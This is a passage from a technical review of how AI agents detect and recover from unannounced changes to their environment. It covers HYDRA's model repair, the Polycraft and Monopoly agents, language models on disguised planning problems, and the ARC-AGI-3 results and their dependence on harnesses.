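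- Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent's goals, plans, scoring and skills. For instance, a rock is an obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a robot bulldozer.

They propose measuring complexity by dimensionality, sparsity and diversity, and hope to use these measures to predict difficulty quantitatively. But their own examples show that a more complex environment doesn't always make a task harder. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but it can make the task easier by blocking a wrong path. A self-driving car operates in a far more complex environment than a chess program, yet driving forward one meter is much easier than beating a strong opponent at chess.

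Their example of an autonomous underwater vehicle shows why complexity still matters. In the simulator where its developers built it, every change in the vehicle's readings meant that something important had changed. In the sea, many slightly different readings can describe effectively the same situation. Software designed for the simpler simulator keeps reporting discrepancies and making new plans, and the vehicle may freeze or drift off course. The developers solved this by grouping similar readings. In SAIL-ON's terms, the original software would have had a very high rate of false alarms, though the real problem was that its developers had tested it in too simple a world.

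Other researchers have tried to predict the difficulty of individual novelties, so that it can be separated from an agent's ability. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a measure of how hard it is to notice a new kind of object in Angry Birds, and describes an experiment with human players to validate it. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) estimates how hard it is to perform a familiar task after a change, by comparing the task's possible solutions before and after. For several novelties, adaptive agents passed less often, on average, as the predicted difficulty rose.

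These results qualify Holder and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty can't be measured in advance. Evaluators who know the novelty and can work out its solutions may be able to rank changes within one domain. But an average correlation does not predict how well a particular agent will do. For instance, if a level is mirrored, the old shots may all fail, but an agent that recognizes the reflection can easily find ones that work.

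### Public test environments

The grid-world test environments NovGrid and NovelGym are public, so other researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, but an agent's developers can also see the available novelties.

NovGrid, by Balloch and colleagues, comes with 11 ready-made novelties and lets the experimenter choose the training episode in which one appears. The agent then continues to learn, and its performance curve shows how far its score falls, how long it takes to recover and where it levels off. This method suits slow learners, such as the agent with the swapped keys, better than a short tournament does. In a 40-game Monopoly tournament, an agent that learned as slowly would probably look the same as one that couldn't adapt at all. NovGrid also keeps the number of actions and the size and shape of the observations constant, so an agent can't fail merely because it receives data in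 an unfamiliar format.

Goel and colleagues designed NovelGym's metrics to work with any type of agent, and to compare a novelty-aware agent with an otherwise similar agent that is not novelty-aware. The similarity matters because a change may be novel to one agent and not to another. If the experimenter flips a room's layout, an agent that has memorized the room faces a novelty, while an agent that navigates by measuring its distance to nearby objects may not. If the memorizing agent were the baseline, the other agent would get a high PTI for having better sensors, even if it had not adapted.

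NovelGym also lets experimenters combine several changes, such as a new layout, a new crafting recipe and an action with a different effect. An independent evaluator could use the public software to build combinations that no developer has seen, keep them secret during the test and publish them afterward. Reviewers could then rerun the experiment, though the developers would still know which kinds of change to expect.

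## What lets an agent recover from a novelty, and how well does it work?

The agent whose two door keys swapped roles needed about 300,000 steps to adjust, because it could only continue its ordinary training. Other agents have recovered from a change within a few games. These agents keep an explicit model of the world, look for the part that has become wrong, and change only that part.

### Predicting, comparing and repairing

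*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of this kind called HYDRA, which SAIL-ON partly funded. HYDRA's model uses PDDL+, an extension of the PDDL planning languages. In earlier versions of PDDL, the world changes only when the agent acts. PDDL+ adds events and processes, which happen whenever their conditions hold. In Angry Birds, a bird's flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event.

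HYDRA repeats the following cycle:

1. Find a plan that reaches the goal according to the model, and record the state the model predicts at each step.
2. Carry out the plan and record what actually happens.
3. Measure the gap between the two records. If it is below a threshold, keep the model.
4. If the gap is too large, try small changes to the model until one brings the gap below the threshold.
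5. Plan again with the repaired model.

For a record of n states, the gap is

C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖,

where sᵢ is the observed state at step i and ŝᵢ is the predicted one. Small errors in measurement and rounding build up during a game even when nothing has changed, so the factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

One experiment used CartPole++, a version of CartPole in which the agent can push the cart in four directions. The novelty raises the cart's mass from 1 to 10. Under the usual equations for ordinary CartPole, a push then raises the cart's velocity by about 0.02 instead of 0.195. If the pole is leaning but not moving, steady pushes can right it from up to about 43° with the normal cart, but only from about 6° with the heavy one. The game ends when the pole leans about 9.5°. A planner that still uses the old model may therefore let the pole lean 7°, expecting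 to right it later, when the heavy cart makes that impossible.

The gap C now exceeds its threshold of 0.009. HYDRA can adjust 14 numbers in its model, each by a fixed step, such as 1 for the mass of the cart or 0.1 for the length of the pole. For each candidate change, it simulates the game it has just played and recalculates C. It explores the most promising candidates first and prefers repairs with few steps. In one repair that Mohan and colleagues report, HYDRA added 9 to the mass of the cart and changed nothing else. This gave the correct mass and reduced C to 0.0068.

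Each of the 14 numbers can go up or down, so there are 28 possible changes at every step and 28⁹, or about 10¹³, sequences of nine changes. Many sequences lead to the same model, and the search skips most of the rest, but it still took 19 seconds. A "focused" version, in which each candidate model changes only one number, has at most 28 × 9 = 252 candidates within nine steps and took 1.34 seconds on average. It assumes that the novelty has a single cause, which Mohan and colleagues justify by pointing out that independent faults rarely occur together. This is reasonable for worn parts, but less so for a vehicle that enters an unfamiliar region, where many things may differ at once.

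The search can also settle on a wrong explanation. Reducing the force of the pushes from 10 to 1 would also take nine steps, and by the same equations, the effects of a push would be only about 2% smaller than on the heavy cart. Plans based on either explanation would be very similar, so the agent could recover with the wrong one. The error would matter if wind later began to push the cart, because wind would move a light cart more than a heavy one.

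### Repair compared with further training

Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with three other agents. One was the same planner without the repair step. The other two used a DQN that had learned to play the default game perfectly, and only one of them continued to train. Each agent played 10 trials of 30 games, and the cart became heavier after the seventh game of each trial.

| Agent | Score just after the change | Recovery |
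|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | About 40% | About 100% in as few as 6 games |
| Planner without repair | About 40% | None |
| DQN that continues to train | About 20% | About 40% after 300 games |
| Fixed DQN | About 20% | None |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so HYDRA's fastest recoveries took no more than 1,200 steps, while the DQN agent was still far from its old score after 300 games, or up to 60,000 steps. The 300-game figure is only a rough indication, because the trials lasted 30 games and the paper doesn't describe the longer run that must have produced it.

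The comparison also gives HYDRA a large head start, because its designers had supplied the correct equations of motion, with the cart's mass as one of the adjustable numbers. HYDRA had to find one new value, while the DQN agent had to adjust a network with more than 260,000 weights. The comparison includes only one standard DQN, so it doesn't show how fast better learning methods would recover. LUMOS, for example, undid a rotation of a simulated robot's observations in at most 30,600 steps, without a hand-written model.

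Tests with higher gravity in CartPole++ show when repair is needed. When gravity rose from 9.81 to 20, HYDRA's score hardly fell and it made no repairs. At 40, it attempted one repair in 30% of the trials and did only slightly worse. At 80, the pole became uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept looking for a repair that would help. Regret, as Boult and colleagues use the term, was then zero because no agent could have done better. HYDRA has no test for this, and prediction errors trigger its repairs whether or not a repair could improve its score.

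Doubling the force of the pushes cut HYDRA's score by 80% to 90%, but it recovered within a couple of games, estimating the new force as 20 or 21 (the true value was 20). With four times the force, HYDRA sometimes repaired its model incorrectly after a single game, then corrected it after more games. Changes in force barely affected the CartPole agent of Boult and colleagues, probably because it chose one push at a time. HYDRA, by contrast, plans up to 200 steps ahead, so errors in its model accumulate.

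### Recovery with a rougher model

HYDRA's model of Angry Birds is less accurate than its model of CartPole++, which is almost exact, and small inaccuracies sometimes make the agent fail ordinary levels. Its designers therefore set a much higher threshold for repair in Angry Birds and compared only what matters most for play, which is which pigs survive and how high each bird flies. HYDRA could adjust three numbers: gravity, the birds' launch velocity and the pigs' resistance to damage.

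In five trials, gravity increased after the seventh game, so birds fell short of their targets. The time HYDRA took to find a useful repair varied a lot, but its performance had recovered by the 28th game. Recovery took about 20 games, even though a single adjustable number could describe the change exactly.

HYDRA's second way to detect changes in Angry Birds is a neural network that predicts the reward for each shot. Mohan and colleagues measured how well the network's prediction errors separated changed levels from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting birds and 0.87 when a butterfly restored nearby pigs' health, but only 0.54 for a new kind of block or bird and 0.53 for a storm. This method will miss novelties that seldom affect rewards, so HYDRA also checks for unfamiliar objects.

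HYDRA can sometimes recover without working out what has changed. In one altered level, hitting the lower of two pigs brings down a wooden platform, and the falling blocks then shield the other pig. HYDRA normally aims at the lower pig first, and it could no longer win by always doing so. Adding a simple rule that moves the first task on its list to the end made it shoot at the other pig first, and it then won about half of its games. It lost the rest because the shot was difficult.

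The same design also worked in PogoStick, a crafting game where the agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. The novelty made each tree yield two, three or five times as many logs. HYDRA corrected its model after one game, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. The experiment didn't include a planner that kept the old model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the repair.

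Mohan and colleagues chose novelties that they expected HYDRA to detect and accommodate. Their experiments therefore show that the method can be very fast when it applies, but not how often it applies.

### When an action stops working

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe a broader test in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*. Their agent, built mainly at Tufts University, also crafts a pogo stick, in Polycraft, a simulated world based on Minecraft. It has to mine diamonds and platinum, trade with other characters, and collect rubber from a tree with a tree tap, while a rival competes for the same materials.

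The agent stores facts about the world and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. A planner combines the actions into a plan. The agent checks the preconditions before each action and the effects afterward, and its response depends on what went wrong.

| What fails | How the agent responds |
|---|---|
| The planner finds no plan | Explores other rooms, opens containers and approaches other characters |
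| A precondition that should hold does not | Corrects its facts and plans again |
| An action has only some of its expected effects | Rewrites the action's effects and plans again |
| An action has no effect | Repeats it, looks for a missing precondition, tries related actions, and finally learns a replacement |

For example, suppose the agent can no longer break trees with its bare hands. It knows that other materials require a tool, so it can guess that trees now do too, pick up a tool and try again. This agent can add a new condition to an action, whereas HYDRA, as published, could only have adjusted numbers.

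The agent uses reinforcement learning only as a last resort. The learner earns a reward when it achieves the effect of the failed action and the planner can then finish the task. It therefore only has to learn a replacement for that action, and the planner handles the rest. Two neural networks help detect novelties. One learns how other characters normally behave and flags unlikely actions. The other learns to reconstruct ordinary images of the world, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something unfamiliar is in view.

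An independent team tested the agent on 288 novelties, running three 50-game tournaments for each one. The first 5 to 20 games of a tournament were unchanged. The developers knew 216 of the novelties while they built the agent, and the published averages don't separate these from the 72 concealed ones, so the results are weaker evidence about unforeseen changes.

| Version of the agent | Changes correctly detected | Tournaments with false alarms | Changed games in which it built the pogo stick |
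|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and symbolic exploration | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With the model of other characters | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The version that was best at detecting changes was the worst at building pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the two added parts interfere with each other. As the learner explores, it alters the world, so other characters change their behavior. The agent may treat their new behavior as another novelty and spend more time exploring. But each version had only one run, so differences of two or three percentage points could be partly due to chance. Detection from images alone did much worse, with false alarms in 34% of tournaments.

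Success also varies widely by type of novelty, which averages don't show. The basic version succeeded in 94% of games after changes to other characters' actions, 83% with new objects, 59% with changed attributes, and 41% with changes to the environment as a whole, such as wind. But it correctly detected only 61% of the changes to actions, its lowest rate for any type, so deliberate adaptation can't explain all of its success in those games.

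In one test, for example, the rival began mining diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The basic version happened to mine diamonds early, so it did well without detecting the change. The evaluators also ran a planner that couldn't handle novelty, and Goel and colleagues report that it did significantly worse after the changes. They don't give its scores, which would show how much of the agent's success came from adapting.

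A separate experiment, in a simpler version of the game, tested how much reinforcement learning helps when the other methods fail. On four novelties designed to require it, the basic agent built the pogo stick in 0% to 5% of games. With the learner, the rates rose to 10%, 21%, 21% and 59%. The learner started from scratch and had at most 50 games of 600 steps, or 30,000 steps in all. The agent with the swapped keys needed ten times as many, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The learner has the advantage of replacing only one action, but its success rates on three of the four novelties are still low.

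### One step ahead in Monopoly

The agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* looks only one move ahead. It estimates the value of the position that would follow each available move and picks the move with the highest estimate. Its developers decided against searching further because dice, cards and three opponents create too many possible continuations for the time limit of three hours per game. They also decided against training a large neural network to evaluate positions, because they didn't know which rules would change.

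The agent instead calculates the value of a position from the current numbers in the game:

V = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly potential.

The first term is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. The next two estimate the rent it will receive minus the rent it will pay, one over five turns and the other over five circuits of the board. The last estimates the rent from completing and developing its best color group, halved for each property in the group that it still lacks.

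In default Monopoly, an agent that owns Boardwalk but not Park Place divides the potential of the blue group by 2. If the 20 properties outside the blue group all turned green, an agent with five of them would lack 15, so it would divide the potential of the green group by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. It would stop pursuing a green monopoly as soon as it read the new colors, with no further learning. Two other rules make it keep enough cash to survive unlucky cards and the highest rent it might owe in the next round.

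SAIL-ON's evaluators ran trials of 100 games against three copies of a simple rule-based player, and each trial had one hidden novelty. The table shows the agent's results and those of the best rival team in each setting.

| Novelty | Changes detected by the agent | Agent's win rate | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
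| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

Here, the representation novelties were changes to properties' positions and color groups. The agent detected at most about half of them but won as often as in the default game. It could do so because its formula uses the current board directly, whether or not the agent reports a change.

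The comparison with rivals is hard to interpret because the agent was already 13 percentage points ahead before any novelty, and its lead shrank to 3 points with medium class novelties. The best rival may also be a different team in each row.

The agent did worst on hard class novelties, winning 29% of games, close to the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Class novelties include new kinds of property and new actions, and a formula built from the familiar parts of Monopoly may have no term for them. That explanation can't be checked without knowing the novelties, which the evaluators kept secret from the developers.

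### Changes that the model cannot express

All these agents depend on choices their designers made in advance, and making those choices may have been the hard part. HYDRA recovered from a heavier cart because its designers had included the cart's mass among the 14 adjustable numbers. If a novelty affects something the designers left out, the agent may have no repair that works.

A steady wind in CartPole++ would be such a case. HYDRA's model has no parameter for an outside force, but it has separate ones for the force of pushes in each direction. If the wind pushes the cart to the right with a force of 5, the agent could model right pushes as 5 units stronger and left pushes as 5 units weaker. The focused search would never find this repair, because it requires changing two parameters. Even if the general search found it, the model would still leave out the wind whenever the agent pushed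 forward or backward.

The Monopoly agent has similar gaps. As the paper describes them, none of the four terms in its formula accounts for taxes. Kejriwal and Thomas recommend holding more cash if each tax location is stretched over five slots, but the agent would have no clear reason to do so. The formula also wouldn't change if the game ended after 100 turns and the player with the most cash won.

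The hidden tests partly answer the objection. The Monopoly agent's developers didn't know the novelties, yet the terms they chose were good enough for the agent to beat the other teams in eight of the nine settings. But the evaluators created the novelties by changing the simulator's description of the game, and the agent read most of its numbers from that same description. A change in rent was easy to account for because the simulator and the agent both already had a number called rent. A robot that had to infer a change from its camera wouldn't have that advantage.

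Sometimes an agent's model can represent the right response to a novelty, but its search leaves that response out. In one Polycraft novelty, the Tufts agent can no longer collect rubber from a tree tap in the usual way and has to break the tap instead. It already knows how to break things, but to save time, its designers made it look for alternatives only when the failed action involves a single object. Collecting rubber involves both a tap and a tree, so the agent usually gives up. On rare occasions, its rival cuts down the tree first. The agent then breaks the tap to move it to another tree, unexpectedly receives the rubber, and adds this effect to its list of actions.

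Reinforcement learning can get around some of these limits because it doesn't need to explain the change. In another novelty, birch trees stop producing rubber, and the basic agent fails whenever its plan uses a birch. The reinforcement learner broke every birch in the area, so the planner could only choose oaks. The agent could then complete the task, though it never recorded that birches have no rubber. Such methods could be dangerous in a world that doesn't reset after each game. Goel and colleagues warn that if some actions can't be undone, a learner might destroy every remaining way to reach the goal.

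They also acknowledge that the agent can't form new basic categories of things, and that the kinds of representation it starts with are a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture. Learning within their design doesn't remove this limit. Hand-built models aren't the only ones limited in this way, because, as Langley argued, learning from little experience always requires some restriction. The DQN agent in CartPole++ had far fewer restrictions and learned far more slowly.

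Designers can allow more kinds of changes to a model, and Mohan and colleagues plan to let HYDRA add or remove conditions, effects and whole processes. But each added kind of change enlarges the search. If HYDRA's focused search could change two of its 14 numbers at once, by up to nine steps each, the number of candidates would rise from 252 to nearly 30,000. More candidates would also fit a single game about equally well, so the agent would need more games to tell them apart.

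## Do large pretrained models cope with novelty?

HYDRA and the Polycraft agent could respond only to changes that their designers had given them a way to express. Large language models are far less restricted. Their developers first train them to predict text from much of the written record (pretraining), then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such a model can state a new rule in a sentence or write a short program that simulates it, but it still has to find the right rule.

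### The argument restated

Kejriwal and Thomas had in mind an agent that trained on one default version of a domain and couldn't stop to retrain when the domain changed, a description that fits pretrained models poorly.

Large pretrained models have no single default domain. A policy trained only on default Monopoly is never trained on a board without 40 slots, but a language model's training data probably includes text about house rules, foreign editions and other board games. That coverage is uneven, though. Far more text deals with ordinary chess than with the chess variant Horde, so a model may still apply the usual rules when a game looks familiar.

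Pretrained models can also adapt within a conversation. Their policy has the form π_θ(a | h), where θ stands for the network's parameters and h for its context, the record of what the model has received and written so far. The parameters stay fixed during use, but the model can act differently as h grows. For example, a model with the information that its controls work normally could detect the corridor's mirrored display after one press and reverse its readings from then on. This reduces the need for retraining, provided that h still contains the observation when it is relevant.

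The other difficulty is that outsiders can rarely check what a model has already seen. Boult and colleagues' definition of world novelty relies on a full record of the agent's experience. Experimenters could keep such a record for a SAIL-ON agent, but nobody outside the developer has one for a commercial language model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a case from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which are grids of integers that stand for colors. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the color each integer stood for, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the name of the benchmark. The foundation concludes that the model's training data contained many of these puzzles.

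### Planning problems in disguise

Experimenters can partly get around this problem by disguising a familiar task. The usual example is Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time until they form the required towers. A file in the planning language PDDL defines the rules. For example, the arm can stack a block it is holding on another block that has nothing on top of it.

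Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but changes the names. The version in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) renames "on" to "pred7" and "stack" to "act3". The prompt doesn't mention the renaming, and its request for a valid plan is worded the same as in the ordinary test.

This is a pure re-encoding that is unusually easy to undo. The standard problem has five kinds of fact and four actions, so there are 5! × 4! = 2,880 ways to match the new names to the old. Only 24 of these pair facts and actions that involve the same number of objects, and comparing preconditions and effects identifies the correct one. A solver doesn't need to find the match, because the file contains everything necessary to plan with the new names. Renaming therefore makes essentially no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only the stated rules.

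Disguising the names in a planning task can make a large difference to a language model. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared several models with three classical planners on eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. With the ordinary names, the best language model solved 35 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, while the best planner solved 29 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. GPT-4.1, a weaker and now rather old model, solved 20 tasks across the eight domains with ordinary names and none with disguised names. It must have relied on what the words meant, since only the names had changed. This result doesn't show how much the newest models depend on names.

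Success on a disguised problem is also ambiguous, because a model might plan from the rules as written or might recognize Blocksworld under the new names and recall how to solve it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) traces the disguised version it uses to a 2023 dataset, so later models may well have trained on examples of the disguise. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recasts Blocksworld as a problem about paths through a graph, not just renaming it. This makes the original problem harder to recognize, but solutions to the new problem still correspond to solutions to the original.

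### Familiar games with altered rules

Recognizing the original problem helps when it has only been disguised, but can hurt when the rules have changed. In ordinary Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up always works. Suppose an experimenter keeps all the names but limits the table to three stacks. With four or more blocks, this strategy may now fail at the first stage. A classical planner would take the new rule into account automatically, while a language model that recognized Blocksworld might produce the old strategy.

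A model could therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other. A good score on Mystery Blocksworld shows that the model doesn't need the familiar names, but it doesn't show that the model would follow an unfamiliar rule when the names are familiar.

The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues was better at following the rules of a variant than at playing it well, but it had learned only from chess positions. A language model could also draw on what people have written about the variant.

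Some evidence for language models comes from commercial games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI cites a demonstration in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel, and the training data could have included a lot about the original. OpenAI also mentions that the model beat the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around the board.

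A developer chose to mention these successes, without giving the number of attempts or a comparison with an unaltered game. They show that such a model can sometimes play under rules it has not encountered in exactly that form, but not how much an altered rule lowers its performance. Measuring that would require the same model to play matched versions with and without the change.

### Games without instructions

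The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games, in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colors and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Players get no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The original prompt for AI models contained little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

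The designers avoided language, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go". They allowed only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

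The foundation published 25 of the games and withheld 110. It tests commercial models on 55 of the withheld games, the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, because the designers wanted to measure how efficiently it learns. If a typical successful human completes level l in h_l actions and the agent takes a_l, the agent's score for the level is

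S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²).

*Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model unknown environments, gives this version. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the limit of 1.15, which would allow 132% for a level, but the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%.

Level l has a weight of l, so later levels count for more. The score for a game is the weighted average over all its levels, and levels the agent doesn't finish score zero. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has six levels and people need 20 actions for each. An agent that completes the first three in 20, 40 and 25 actions gets level scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.64. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64)/21 ≈ 16%. If it had matched the human count on all three levels, it would have scored 6/21 ≈ 29%.

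The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. An agent that finished just before the cutoff would score only (1/5)² = 4% on that level, so the rule saves money with little effect on the scores.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

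### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The table shows some 2026 scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that passes each observation to the model, keeps a record of the game and sends the model's actions back to the game.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
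| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure is from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation had time to test that model at only one level of reasoning effort, so 30.16% may not have been its best score. The conditions also changed slightly over the year, because the foundation revised its prompt to invite models to carry information from turn to turn. It did not retest six earlier models, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the later rise.

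ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept compact notes in its own notation, recording where things were, which rules it had inferred and what it planned to do. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Some levels take people fewer than five actions and others about 50, so Astra worked out new rules from very little experience.

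Other developers' models have since reached similar scores. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the 62.7% on the Standard harness.

### Does the model adapt, or the software around it?

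With the Standard harness, the model receives only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarizes long conversations, using features the model's developer built for its products. OpenAI had already tested similar features on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the foundation's harness at the time discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

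| Model and games | Visible notes only | Reasoning preserved, history summarized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, low reasoning | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, no reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's parameters were the same in both columns, so the software accounts for the difference between them. The software preserved more of what the model had seen and worked out, but it contained no knowledge of the games, so the model still had to infer the rules. Since its parameters don't change during play, such a model can store what it learns about a game only in its context. Removing part of the context makes the model forget, much as erasing the repaired value for the cart's mass would make HYDRA forget.

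Better memory alone is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features and easier games but reached only 38.3%, so Astra must also be better at using its memory. The gain of more than 60 points in the bottom row is harder to explain. A model set to do no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the history.

Other harnesses provide knowledge as well as memory. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had done some of the adapting in advance, and their strategies helped only where they fit the game.

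François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, takes a similar position. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings available to every customer. He admits that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem.

That problem has already produced misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% has a further flaw, because the first score is for the public games and the second is for the harder semi-private ones.

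A harness can also let the model write and run code. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winner of the foundation's first milestone prize, a small open-source model that turned the game's state into Python variables and explored the game like a programming problem. When the foundation gave Astra a similar workspace, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze game, it began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, and then modeled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

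This is close to HYDRA's repair cycle, but Astra could add a new process to its model when a game required one, instead of only adjusting numbers chosen in advance.

### Changes that nobody announces

The ARC-AGI-3 prompt says that the task is a game but gives no instructions, so it is obvious that the rules are unknown. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model would detect a change in a familiar task. In SAIL-ON, a familiar game changed without notice, and the agent had to detect that its successful policy might no longer work before it had any reason to explore.

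Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game do introduce some changes. *VISTA* (2026), which tests another harness on the public games, describes them as adding new objects, layouts and constraints to mechanics that the levels share. But the model's input shows which level it is on, which indicates when to expect something new. The designers also intended later levels to build on what the player had already learned, so a player mostly has to extend its model of the game. A Monopoly agent that encounters a third die has to drop an assumption that used to be true.

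The benchmark would be closer to SAIL-ON if an experimenter let a model finish several levels, then swapped two keys in the middle of the next one. The experimenter could measure how many actions the model took before it considered that its controls might have changed, and how often it did so when nothing had changed. A model that wrote a program to compare predictions with observations would be well placed to notice the swap. Astra wrote such a program in a game it recognized it didn't understand, but it might not write one in a game it had played successfully many times.

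The read-only directory described by Singh and colleagues is a suitable example of an unannounced change for agents that work at a computer terminal. An agent should notice it fairly easily, because trying to save a file there would normally produce an error message. A change that produces no error is harder to notice. For example, a tool that used to report prices in dollars might start reporting them in cents. An agent that looked up a $20 book would then receive 2,000, which could be a valid price for something else. It would notice the change only if it compared the number with what it knew about books or with earlier results.

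An agent can act correctly without noticing that the tool has changed. One that checks the units every time would handle the new prices anyway, and one that never buys anything expensive might stop for that reason alone. Experimenters would therefore need to record when the agent first reports or investigates a change, as SAIL-ON did. Holder and colleagues expect language models to help open-world agents by supplying knowledge and adaptive reasoning, but they give no results for this.

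ARC-AGI-3 omits other difficulties too. The foundation points out that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The games also pause while the model computes its next action, and the scores count only actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An underwater vehicle in an unfamiliar current might not have the time or computing power for that much reasoning.

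### General principles or a larger default domain?

These results may mean that broad training has given models the general principles that Kejriwal and Thomas thought were missing. The private games were new and secret, yet Astra worked out their rules faster than most people and wrote them down in a form it could plan with. The foundation describes this as building causal world models, which Richens and Everitt proved a sufficiently robust agent must have. Their theorem doesn't cover games in which each move changes the next situation, so it can't confirm the foundation's description. Still, the behavior is hard to explain as recall of particular games.

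The other interpretation is that training has only enlarged the default domain until it includes the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could happen without anyone memorizing a private puzzle. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, most of those in a hidden test will resemble something in training. The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not, with its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer from a few examples how one grid turns into another.

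Several models on the foundation's list have a pattern of scores that this reading would predict.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |

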